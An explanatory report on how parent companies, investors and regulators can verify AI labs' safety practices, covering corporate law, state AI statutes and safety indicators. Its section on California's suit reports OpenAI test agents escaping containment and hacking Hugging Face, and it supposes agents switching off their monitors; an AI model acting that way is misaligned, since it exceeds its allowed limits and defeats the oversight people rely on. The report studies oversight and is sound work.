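# Verifying safety practices across a corporate group of AI developers and partners

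## What does it mean to verify safety across a group of AI companies?

Verifying safety across a group of AI companies means checking whether one company's statements about its safety practices are true when another company depends on them. Most of the leading AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, have a parent or a few very large shareholders, and they rent computers and buy testing from other firms. A parent is a company or foundation that controls another company, its subsidiary, usually through votes or the power to appoint the board. Such a parent might need to check whether a subsidiary lab monitors the AI agents at work inside it.

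An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human direction. Labs use agents to write software and run experiments. A person or a second program monitors the agents by reading the record of their actions and raising an alarm at a forbidden one, such as copying a password. Customers don't see the agents' work or the monitoring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading labs, that a model can do harm without reaching an outside user, and that developers might keep some dangerous systems for internal use. In that case, testing the public product would reveal little. The parent has to get its information from inside the lab, and the obvious first step is to ask the lab for it.

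### Self-report, verification and audit

Suppose the lab replies that "all agent activity is monitored". This may well be true, but it is a self-report, meaning safety information from the party whose safety is in question.

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their definition does not specify where the evidence comes from, which matters a great deal when companies have invested in each other. A check counts as verification only if it rests on evidence that the claimant did not select or could not easily alter. In an audit, which is broader, an independent party systematically examines a company's claims and practices and compares them with a standard.

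Suppose the lab sends its parent a dashboard listing 9,200 agent sessions for one week, all marked as monitored. The dashboard is a self-report. Suppose also that each session runs on its own rented machine, and that the parent gets the week's bill directly from the cloud host. The bill lists 10,000 machines. The parent has now checked the lab's claim against outside evidence and found 800 sessions, or 8 percent, that need an explanation. Matching counts would have shown that a log probably exists for every session, but not that anybody reads the logs.

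An auditor would first settle what the claim means, including whether "all" covers a session that an engineer starts on a laptop, and whether "monitored" means that software stores a record or that a person looks at an alert within the hour. The auditor would then compare the practice with a written standard, interview the staff on duty and find out who can switch the monitor off. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must still take on trust.

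Much of what labs publish about safety comes in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card describes how a particular model behaved in tests, what risks the lab sees and what safeguards it added. Both are self-reports, though system cards often cite the findings of outside testers, some of whom had non-public information. A framework might include a promise to monitor, and a system card might describe the monitoring in place on the day of release, but a parent company couldn't tell from either document whether the monitor was running on a particular day after that.

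### The party that knows most

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent (here a person or a firm, not software), who then knows more about the work than the principal does and has a stake in what the principal thinks of it. In a corporate group, the lab's managers are best placed to know whether the monitoring works, but the parent company will judge them by the answer. If they report that it doesn't work, they could lose a launch date or part of their budget.

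Labs are under this strain even without a parent company. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They argue that this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early. They also doubt self-assessment because even well-meaning developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of what they build, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. This second problem seems harder for a parent company to address. Rewards and penalties might make a subsidiary more candid, but they will not make it notice what it has overlooked, so someone else has to check its work.

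Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, found problems before release that the developers then fixed. These cases show that outsiders can find problems, but they do not measure how much self-assessment misses in general, because nobody knows how many problems both the developers and the outside testers overlooked.

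A lab's own staff have access to everything but limited credibility. Outside assessors are more credible, but they often have too little access to judge the risk. Most verification arrangements are designed to provide enough of both. Without such an arrangement, honest labs suffer too, because a lab that spent almost nothing on monitoring can publish the same sentence about it as a lab that spent heavily, and an investor who reads both can't tell the labs apart.

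### Four relations, and what each side can see

A parent company is in the strongest position to verify safety practices. It can usually replace a subsidiary's board that withholds information, so in principle it can get the raw logs. In an ordinary month, though, it sees only documents that the subsidiary's staff wrote for it. The subsidiary may know little about how the parent uses those documents.

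A minority investor owns shares without control, and its access to internal information depends mostly on contract. Amazon and Google are the clearest case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that their shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carry no votes. They learn more about the company by renting it computers and reselling its models. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that this lets them see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may gain insight into its operations. This knowledge is useful to a competitor but hardly helps an investor determine whether Anthropic monitors its agents.

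A lab and its testing contractor each have limited information about the other. The contractor works with the model version, testing time and documents that the lab provides. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The lab receives the contractor's findings but may know very little about how the contractor protects its access to the model.

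Rival labs see the least, because they can do little more than read each other's frameworks and system cards and buy each other's products. An assessor who works with several labs can pass general lessons from one to another, which Brundage and colleagues count among the benefits of auditing, though the details would normally stay confidential.

Companies often have several of these relationships at once. Google owns part of Anthropic, hosts its models, sells them to customers and competes with them with its Gemini models. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". So when Google asks Anthropic for safety information, Anthropic has to consider whether Google is asking as an investor, host, distributor or competitor.

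### The main groups in late 2026

Ownership and control do not always go together, as at OpenAI. The company completed a restructuring in October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation's safety committee oversees both organizations. The Foundation was still in control in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those holdings, valued at the end of 2025, also give the Foundation a great deal to lose from bad news about its subsidiary.

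Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is less certain. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that Microsoft owns 27 percent and the OpenAI Foundation, the parent, owns 26 percent, but that only the Foundation appoints the board. The percentages are best treated as approximate, since any new issue of shares could have changed them.

Anthropic has no corporate parent. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. Under the terms in that filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors. A company that the co-founders set up holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The special shares that grant these powers carry no claim on profits. The investors with the most money at stake therefore have the least formal power over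 the board.

SpaceX has built a group of AI companies by buying them. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that xAI, the lab behind the Grok models, was already a SpaceX subsidiary when SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). xAI and Cursor are now affiliates, meaning companies under the same control.

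Nvidia, the chip designer, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but will not be its parent company until the deal closes. Nvidia, already an investor in Hugging Face, announced the agreement on 3 September in a post by its chief executive, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The US Department of Justice has since asked how the purchase would affect competition, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. On 4 December the deal still needed regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

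| Tie | Relation | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Parent and subsidiary | In force since October 2025 | Future of Life Institute; EconoTimes |
| Alphabet and Google DeepMind | Parent and a lab within its subsidiary Google | In force; the entry for the lab dates from winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute; NDTV |
| SpaceX and xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Parent and subsidiary | In force | Associated Press; Bloomberg |
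| SpaceX and Cursor | Parent and subsidiary | Closed on 14 August 2026, for $60 billion | Bloomberg |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Investor and prospective parent | Agreed for $12.93 billion; not closed on 4 December 2026 | Huang; EconoTimes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Minority investor and lab | About 27 percent; weakly sourced | Pritchard |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Minority investor, cloud host and reseller | 14.6 percent, without votes, at the share sale of 19 November 2026 | Lichtenberg |
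| Google and Anthropic | Minority investor, cloud host, reseller and rival | 13.4 percent, without votes, at the same date | Lichtenberg |

### How a group differs from a single firm

A single firm already has a principal-agent problem between its engineers and its board, and in a group the reporting chain is longer. For example, an engineer might note that the monitor was off for six hours on two clusters of machines. The safety team then reports a brief outage in its weekly summary, and managers write in their quarterly paper that monitoring is in place. The subsidiary's board accepts the paper and, without anyone having lied, the parent receives a page marked green.

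A safety finding that goes from an engineer to the safety team, then to managers, the subsidiary's board and finally the parent company is handed over four times. If an awkward finding has a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others, about 66 percent of such findings (0.9⁴) reach the parent. The 90 percent figure is an assumption, and the true rate is unknown. The losses are also unlikely to be random, because people have most reason to soften the findings that would embarrass them most.

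Units within a group may also use the same terms differently. Cursor started out building on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while xAI trained its own, so the two could easily have come to SpaceX with different definitions of an agent session. If so, their combined monitoring figures would have no clear meaning. The mismatch would be even larger with Hugging Face. Huang says the platform has more than 3 million shared models, and for most of them the pressing safety question is presumably what people upload and download. A form that Nvidia wrote for a lab with its own internal agents would not cover that. Even the proposal by Brundage and colleagues concentrates on closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and they say that only part of it applies to open models.

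A failure at one company can also spread to others, and contracts can spread it as far as ownership can. In July, before the purchase closed, SpaceX and Cursor launched a joint model, Grok 4.5, so a flaw in it could appear in both companies' products. SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, Bloomberg reports, so a security breach in its data centres might affect two of its rivals. Sales through other companies' cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus, so a fault in Claude would reach many customers whose contracts are with another company.

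A parent company can learn only so much by checking one unit at a time. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined the model. For example, SpaceX could confirm that Cursor logs every action its agents take and still not know whether the model those agents use is safe to run.

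## Who has the right to ask for safety information?

Nobody has a general right to see a lab's safety records. A company that wants them has to rely on its shares, a board seat, a contract or a statute, and these give access to very different records. Suppose several outsiders want one week of logs from the program that monitors a lab's AI agents, and a list of the alarms that staff acted on. Their chances of getting these records depend mostly on how much power they have over the lab's board.

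### Rights that come with ownership

A controlling parent is the hardest to refuse, because it can replace the subsidiary's board. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, it can normally do this without giving a reason, and often by written consent instead of at a meeting. The parent can't order a subsidiary's engineer to hand over logs, but a board that fears removal will usually provide them, along with unreleased test results and access to the staff who can explain them. A reluctant subsidiary is more likely to stall than refuse, for example by sending only a summary or objecting that the logs contain customers' data or legal advice. A subsidiary with other shareholders has a better argument for withholding information, because its directors owe duties to all shareholders and shouldn't give one of them trade secrets for its private use.

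The OpenAI Foundation gained a further right to safety information through a regulator's negotiations with OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with the company before its restructuring, and his office announced concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Under the resulting memorandum, the chair of the Foundation's safety committee can attend the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer and receive the board papers. The chair also gets the same safety information as the business's directors.

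A director can go further and ask for the logs. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and a company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which gives them a reason to ask. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery treated the right as almost unlimited, with only a few exceptions. For example, a director can agree to limits in advance, and a company can withhold its legal advice from a director who has plainly become its adversary. The court added that when a director openly represents an investor, the investor is generally entitled to the same information. A board seat could therefore give a minority investor much more access to the logs than its shares would.

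Ordinary shareholders have a much narrower right under the same section, and Delaware narrowed it again in March 2025. A shareholder must make a written demand under oath, state a proper purpose and describe the records with reasonable particularity. Investigating mismanagement is a proper purpose, but under *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006) a court will order an inspection only if the shareholder has some evidence of wrongdoing. The statute now lists the records that shareholders can inspect, chiefly board and committee minutes, the papers directors received for their decisions, and recent communications to shareholders. Agent logs and engineers' emails aren't on the list. A court can add specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are essential.

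An inspection of this kind lets a shareholder see what the board was told. If the monitor was off for six hours and the board paper reported that monitoring was in place, the shareholder would receive that incorrect report. Inspection is therefore a poor way to discover a failure, though it could help to show afterwards whether the directors knew about it.

Holders of non-voting shares also have this right, so Amazon and Google would have it at Anthropic unless they waived it, which private companies often ask investors to do. The right does not cover every lab, as SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas has its own rules.

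As public benefit corporations, OpenAI Group and Anthropic must also give their shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how far they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must include the standards they applied and objective facts. Each company reports on itself, and its board chooses the standards unless its charter requires an outside one.

### Rights that come with a contract

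Large investors in private companies usually negotiate their own terms instead of relying on section 220. Many American start-ups adapt the model agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. Under it, major investors receive regular financial statements and can inspect the books at reasonable times, but the company can withhold trade secrets and deny competitors access. These terms would cover safety records only if the investor asked for them specifically, for instance by having the company promise to report any serious incident within five days. Such rights tend to end when a company goes public, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

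An investor with an observer seat can read the board papers and hear the board discuss them. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI after the board briefly dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, then gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. The usual terms let a board exclude an observer from any item that involves legal advice, trade secrets or a conflict of interest. A serious safety failure could easily involve all three, so the board might exclude the observer from the most important safety discussions.

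Audit clauses in contracts between customers and suppliers allow one party to inspect how the other performs the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A bank that built such a function on a lab's model could check how the lab protected the bank's data and recorded the bank's sessions. It would have trouble getting logs of the lab's own agents, because these have little to do with the service the bank buys. Suppliers also tend to offer all their customers the same security report, prepared by an accounting firm. This saves time but lets the supplier decide what the report covers. When a lab hires a testing contractor, the lab is the customer, so an audit clause lets the lab inspect the contractor.

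### Confidentiality, competition and liability

Confidentiality can limit what a lab or its cloud host shares, even with someone who has a clear right to ask. The lab may have promised customers to keep their sessions private, and showing legal advice to an outsider can forfeit the advice's protection in court. A cloud host knows how many machines a lab rented but normally owes the lab confidentiality, so Amazon's cloud business can't simply pass what it sees to the people who manage Amazon's investment.

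Securities rules bar listed labs such as Anthropic from privately giving important news to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. A shareholder who agrees can't trade on the news while it remains secret, so an investor who wants to be free to sell might prefer not to hear about a safety problem.

Competition law matters most when the investor is also a rival, as Google is to Anthropic. US law restricts the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and it can treat competitors' exchange of sensitive information as an unlawful restraint of trade. In January 2025 the federal antitrust agencies argued, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that a company couldn't avoid the ban on shared directors by sending observers instead. Under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count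 as one enterprise for agreements in restraint of trade, so the limit on exchanging information affects minority investors far more than parents. A prospective parent such as Nvidia can study Hugging Face's safety records while it waits for clearance, but it may not take over decisions there before the deal closes.

Not all safety information is commercially sensitive. Knowing what share of its agent sessions a lab monitors would give a competitor little help with prices or products, but a test report on an unreleased model might reveal the model's abilities and launch date. Companies often protect sensitive information by letting outside lawyers or experts read the details and pass on only a conclusion, which could work for safety too. Without such an arrangement, the investor will find it hard to tell whether a lab that cites competition law to withhold information is acting in good faith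 or making an excuse.

Parent companies, by contrast, worry that supervising a subsidiary's safety could make them liable for its failures. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the government wanted the former parent of a Michigan chemical plant's owner to help pay to clean up pollution at the plant. The Supreme Court held that owning and controlling a subsidiary in the ordinary way was not enough to make the parent liable. The parent would have to pay if it had misused the subsidiary's separate legal form for wrongful purposes, or if it had itself operated the plant. The Court defined operating as managing or directing work related to pollution, including decisions about compliance with environmental rules. It considered monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies normal for an owner.

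By analogy, a parent company could read a lab's agent logs without becoming responsible for the agents, but it would risk that responsibility if its own staff decided which alarms the lab could ignore. The analogy is loose because the Court was interpreting a hazardous waste statute.

Under English law, a parent company's liability for harm caused by a subsidiary can depend on what the parent said as well as what it did. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine and its British parent over polluted water. The UK Supreme Court held that the parent's duty depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the mine's operations. It added that a parent might also be liable if it claimed in published material to supervise its subsidiaries and then failed to do so. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead in England, and the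 parties later settled, so no court found that Vedanta had broken a duty.

Critics claim that such rules reward parent companies for not looking, and they seem partly right. Under *Bestfoods* a parent can look safely, but what it finds can force an awkward choice. A parent that learns of a six-hour gap in monitoring can order a repair, which might count as running the operation, or leave the gap alone, which might look negligent later because the parent knew. A parent that never asked avoids this choice. *Vedanta* reduces that advantage for parents that advertise their oversight, but less so for those that neither promised oversight nor looked.

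Some evidence suggests that parents take less care when they are protected from liability. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used the fact that some regional courts had been tougher on parents before *Bestfoods*, so the ruling gave parents there new protection. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to others, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution controls. The study measured pollution, not oversight, so it doesn't show whether parents stopped checking on their subsidiaries, but a parent that spent less on controls seems unlikely to have checked them more. Removing a parent's liability altogether would therefore be a poor way to encourage it to check. A duty to report that applies whatever the parent has chosen to find out seems more promising.

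### What the law compels

Several laws now impose reporting duties, and they place them on the lab.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who bears the duty | Who receives non-public information | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Not required |
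| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | The developer | State officials and the auditor | Required every year |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | The model's provider | The European Commission's AI Office | Not required; the code of practice calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | The companies that signed | Nobody has a legal right to it | Promised |

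SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers. According to the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A lab with $20 million in annual revenue is therefore large if a parent with $10 billion in revenue controls it, but not if the same company owns 30 percent of its shares without votes or any other control, because the company's revenue then doesn't count. SB 53 doesn't define control, so people could disagree about whether an investor with a big stake and a big supply contract controls a lab.

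A parent company's revenue counts towards the threshold in SB 53, but the law places no duty on the parent itself. It does not require the parent to check what its subsidiary files, or entitle the parent to a copy.

Large developers have to address internal use in their safety frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Under that definition, a summary might not mention an agent that switched off its monitor for an afternoon. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a minority investor can't get them by asking the state.

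The ban on false statements may be more useful to investors. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about compliance with its own framework. The wording isn't limited to public statements, so it could cover a lab's private assurance to an investor that "all agent activity is monitored". Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so an investor who relied on a false assurance would have to complain to the state or find another legal claim.

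SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This requirement appears in AGORA's text of SB 53, although *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the channel among the ways Illinois went beyond California. A parent company would hear these reports through any directors it appointed to the lab's board, without managers choosing which ones to pass on.

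The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's thresholds and most of its wording, but is stricter in places. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Each repeat violation can carry a $3 million penalty. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

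The RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose their owners. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, but if the company is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50 percent. OpenAI, which is private, would have to name both the Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic, now that it is listed, apparently wouldn't have to name Amazon or Google, despite their other ties to it. The 50 percent threshold poorly suits a group whose most important ties are contracts and minority stakes.

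Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it published. The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A parent company could presumably obtain the full report through its control of the board,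 while a minority investor without a contractual right to it would see only the summary.

Law firms disagree about how much the Illinois auditor has to examine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act's obligations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act and reads it as limiting the audit to the section on safety frameworks. Under that narrower reading, an auditor could approve a developer that followed its framework and never learn that it had failed to report an incident. DLA Piper's reading seems safer to rely on because it rests on the act's wording and Wilson Sonsini shares it.

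The EU AI Act places the duty to provide information on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, so some partners have a legal right to information. This documentation covers the model's abilities and limits but not the lab's internal monitoring. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. Parent companies and investors have none of these powers by statute.

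The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market, so they might not cover a model that a lab kept only for its own research, which SB 53 covers more clearly.

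The White House Accord makes broader promises but has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, it introduces outside audits earlier than Illinois does, and at companies' top level. But nobody can sue a company for failing to appoint an auditor, and an investor would still need a separate right to see the auditor's findings. If a company falsely claimed to have kept its promises, a state might be able to act under ordinary consumer law, which California has used to pursue OpenAI.

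### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. State prosecutors then began to ask for records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, in August, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served one on 30 September. On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in what Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes as the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

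In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger figure comes from the company and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public disclosures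 would have known of about a third of the cases.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents from his investigators. He says it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If this is accurate, a lab can give little information even in response to a subpoena, which is a much stronger demand than any investor can make.

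OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. In September, OpenAI had also published a policy for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how significant an incident was.

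The complaint repeats OpenAI's account that it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. If that account is true, a parent company with every right described above could have asked OpenAI during those days whether its agents were contained and received an honest but wrong answer.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. Courts can instead count violations by the number of people misled, which could make the penalty far larger.

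The complaint's introduction groups the Foundation and its subsidiary as "OpenAI" without separating what each did. The distinction may become important, because the Foundation could argue that it acted as a normal owner, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Bestfoods*, though California is relying on different laws. The state could answer that the Foundation's safety committee had its own oversight role, which Bonta's office helped secure a year earlier.

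No court has ruled on any of this. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. Later press coverage appears to mention neither a formal answer from OpenAI nor a decision.

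## Which indicators show whether safety practices work?

A parent company that can demand any record from its lab still has to decide what to look at each month. Most would choose a short list of safety indicators, which are defined, repeated measures of risk or of how well a safeguard works.

Some indicators describe the present state of a safeguard, such as the share of AI agent sessions that a lab monitors. Safety engineers call these leading indicators because they can worsen before anyone gets hurt. Lagging indicators count past harm and near misses, which are events that would have caused harm under slightly different circumstances. One example is the number of agents that broke out of a lab's test environment. People ultimately care about harm, but serious accidents are rare, so a lab could go years without one while its safeguards decayed. Labs can measure leading indicators every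 week, but these measurements help only if the safeguard actually prevents accidents.

### How BP watched the wrong numbers

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. After an urgent recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP formed and funded an outside panel led by James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State. The panel interviewed more than 700 people and examined how BP oversaw its five American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

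The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment, and a failure can kill many people at once. BP had reduced its injury rates considerably, and its managers took this as a sign that process safety was under control too. But injury rates mostly reflect minor accidents, because explosions are too rare to affect them in a normal year. BP's own investigation, which the panel summarises, found that managers had no adequate early warning of problems and no independent way to see that standards in the plant were deteriorating.

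Even BP's reports for 2005, the year of the explosion, concentrated on injuries. The refining business tracked eight measures, four on injuries and driving accidents and four on the environment. The division above it tracked eleven, but only two of them, oil spills and the completion of agreed safety actions, had any bearing on process safety. The reports that formally reached that division did not show each refinery separately.

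Merging figures like this could also mislead the parent of several AI companies. Suppose one subsidiary monitors 99 percent of its 90,000 agent sessions and another monitors 20 percent of its 10,000. The combined figure is a respectable 91 percent, even though the second subsidiary leaves 8,000 sessions unmonitored.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that some of BP's refineries were probably also failing to detect or report near misses. It reached this conclusion after finding that the ratio of near misses to major incidents ranged from 36 to 1 at the Carson refinery to 1,770 to 1 at Cherry Point. The Cherry Point ratio is unreliable because the refinery had only one major incident in six years. More convincingly, the Whiting refinery recorded ten major incidents from 2000 to 2002 but no "high potential" incidents, BP's term for events whose most serious probable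 outcome was a major incident. In the panel's survey, more than half of the maintenance technicians at three refineries thought that workers did not report every minor incident.

A parent company should be wary of a lab that reports very few near misses. The lab may have excellent safeguards, but it may also be missing incidents because its staff aren't looking for them.

Having the right data was not always enough either. For two years, operators' logs at Whiting had shown too much pressure around seven of eight safety valves, which could have stopped the pressure relief system from working. BP corrected the problem only after the panel's consultants noticed it in March 2006. BP's inquiry found that the problem had lasted seven years, while staff kept putting off changes to the system. Staff had also not followed the refinery's written procedure for repairs when an inspection found leaks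 in this equipment.

The panel had no mandate to find the cause of the Texas City explosion, so its report can't show that better indicators would have prevented it. But after three incidents in 2000 at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, a government report had already criticised the company for judging major hazards by injury rates and for lacking indicators of leaks.

### What refineries measured afterwards

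In March 2007 the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade body, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard set of process safety indicators, according to testimony by API (2012). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry group, published common definitions that December. According to CCPS, API based its standard on these definitions and published it in April 2010.

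The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count leaks, with those of greater consequence in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that has to open. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management, where a company might track overdue inspections. An AI lab could sort its events similarly. An agent's break-in at another company would belong in Tier 1, a break-in attempt that a safeguard blocked in Tier 3, and an overdue repair to the monitor in Tier 4.

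According to API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), the current edition, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside individual plants. Companies also define their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures. Outsiders can therefore compare refineries on past leaks, but companies keep the figures that might warn of future leaks internal. Slides from API show that the three unions on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009, so workers had no representatives on it when the standard was finished.

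### Ten indicators for an AI lab

AI labs have no equivalent standard, but two outside assessments suggest what one might contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish key risk indicators, which measure the level of risk, from key control indicators, which measure how well a safeguard works. They want labs to link the two with a rule. For example, a lab could promise to monitor at least 99 percent of a model's sessions once that model can break into a well-defended network. Someone must also check that staff follow the rule, as the neglected repair procedure at Whiting shows.

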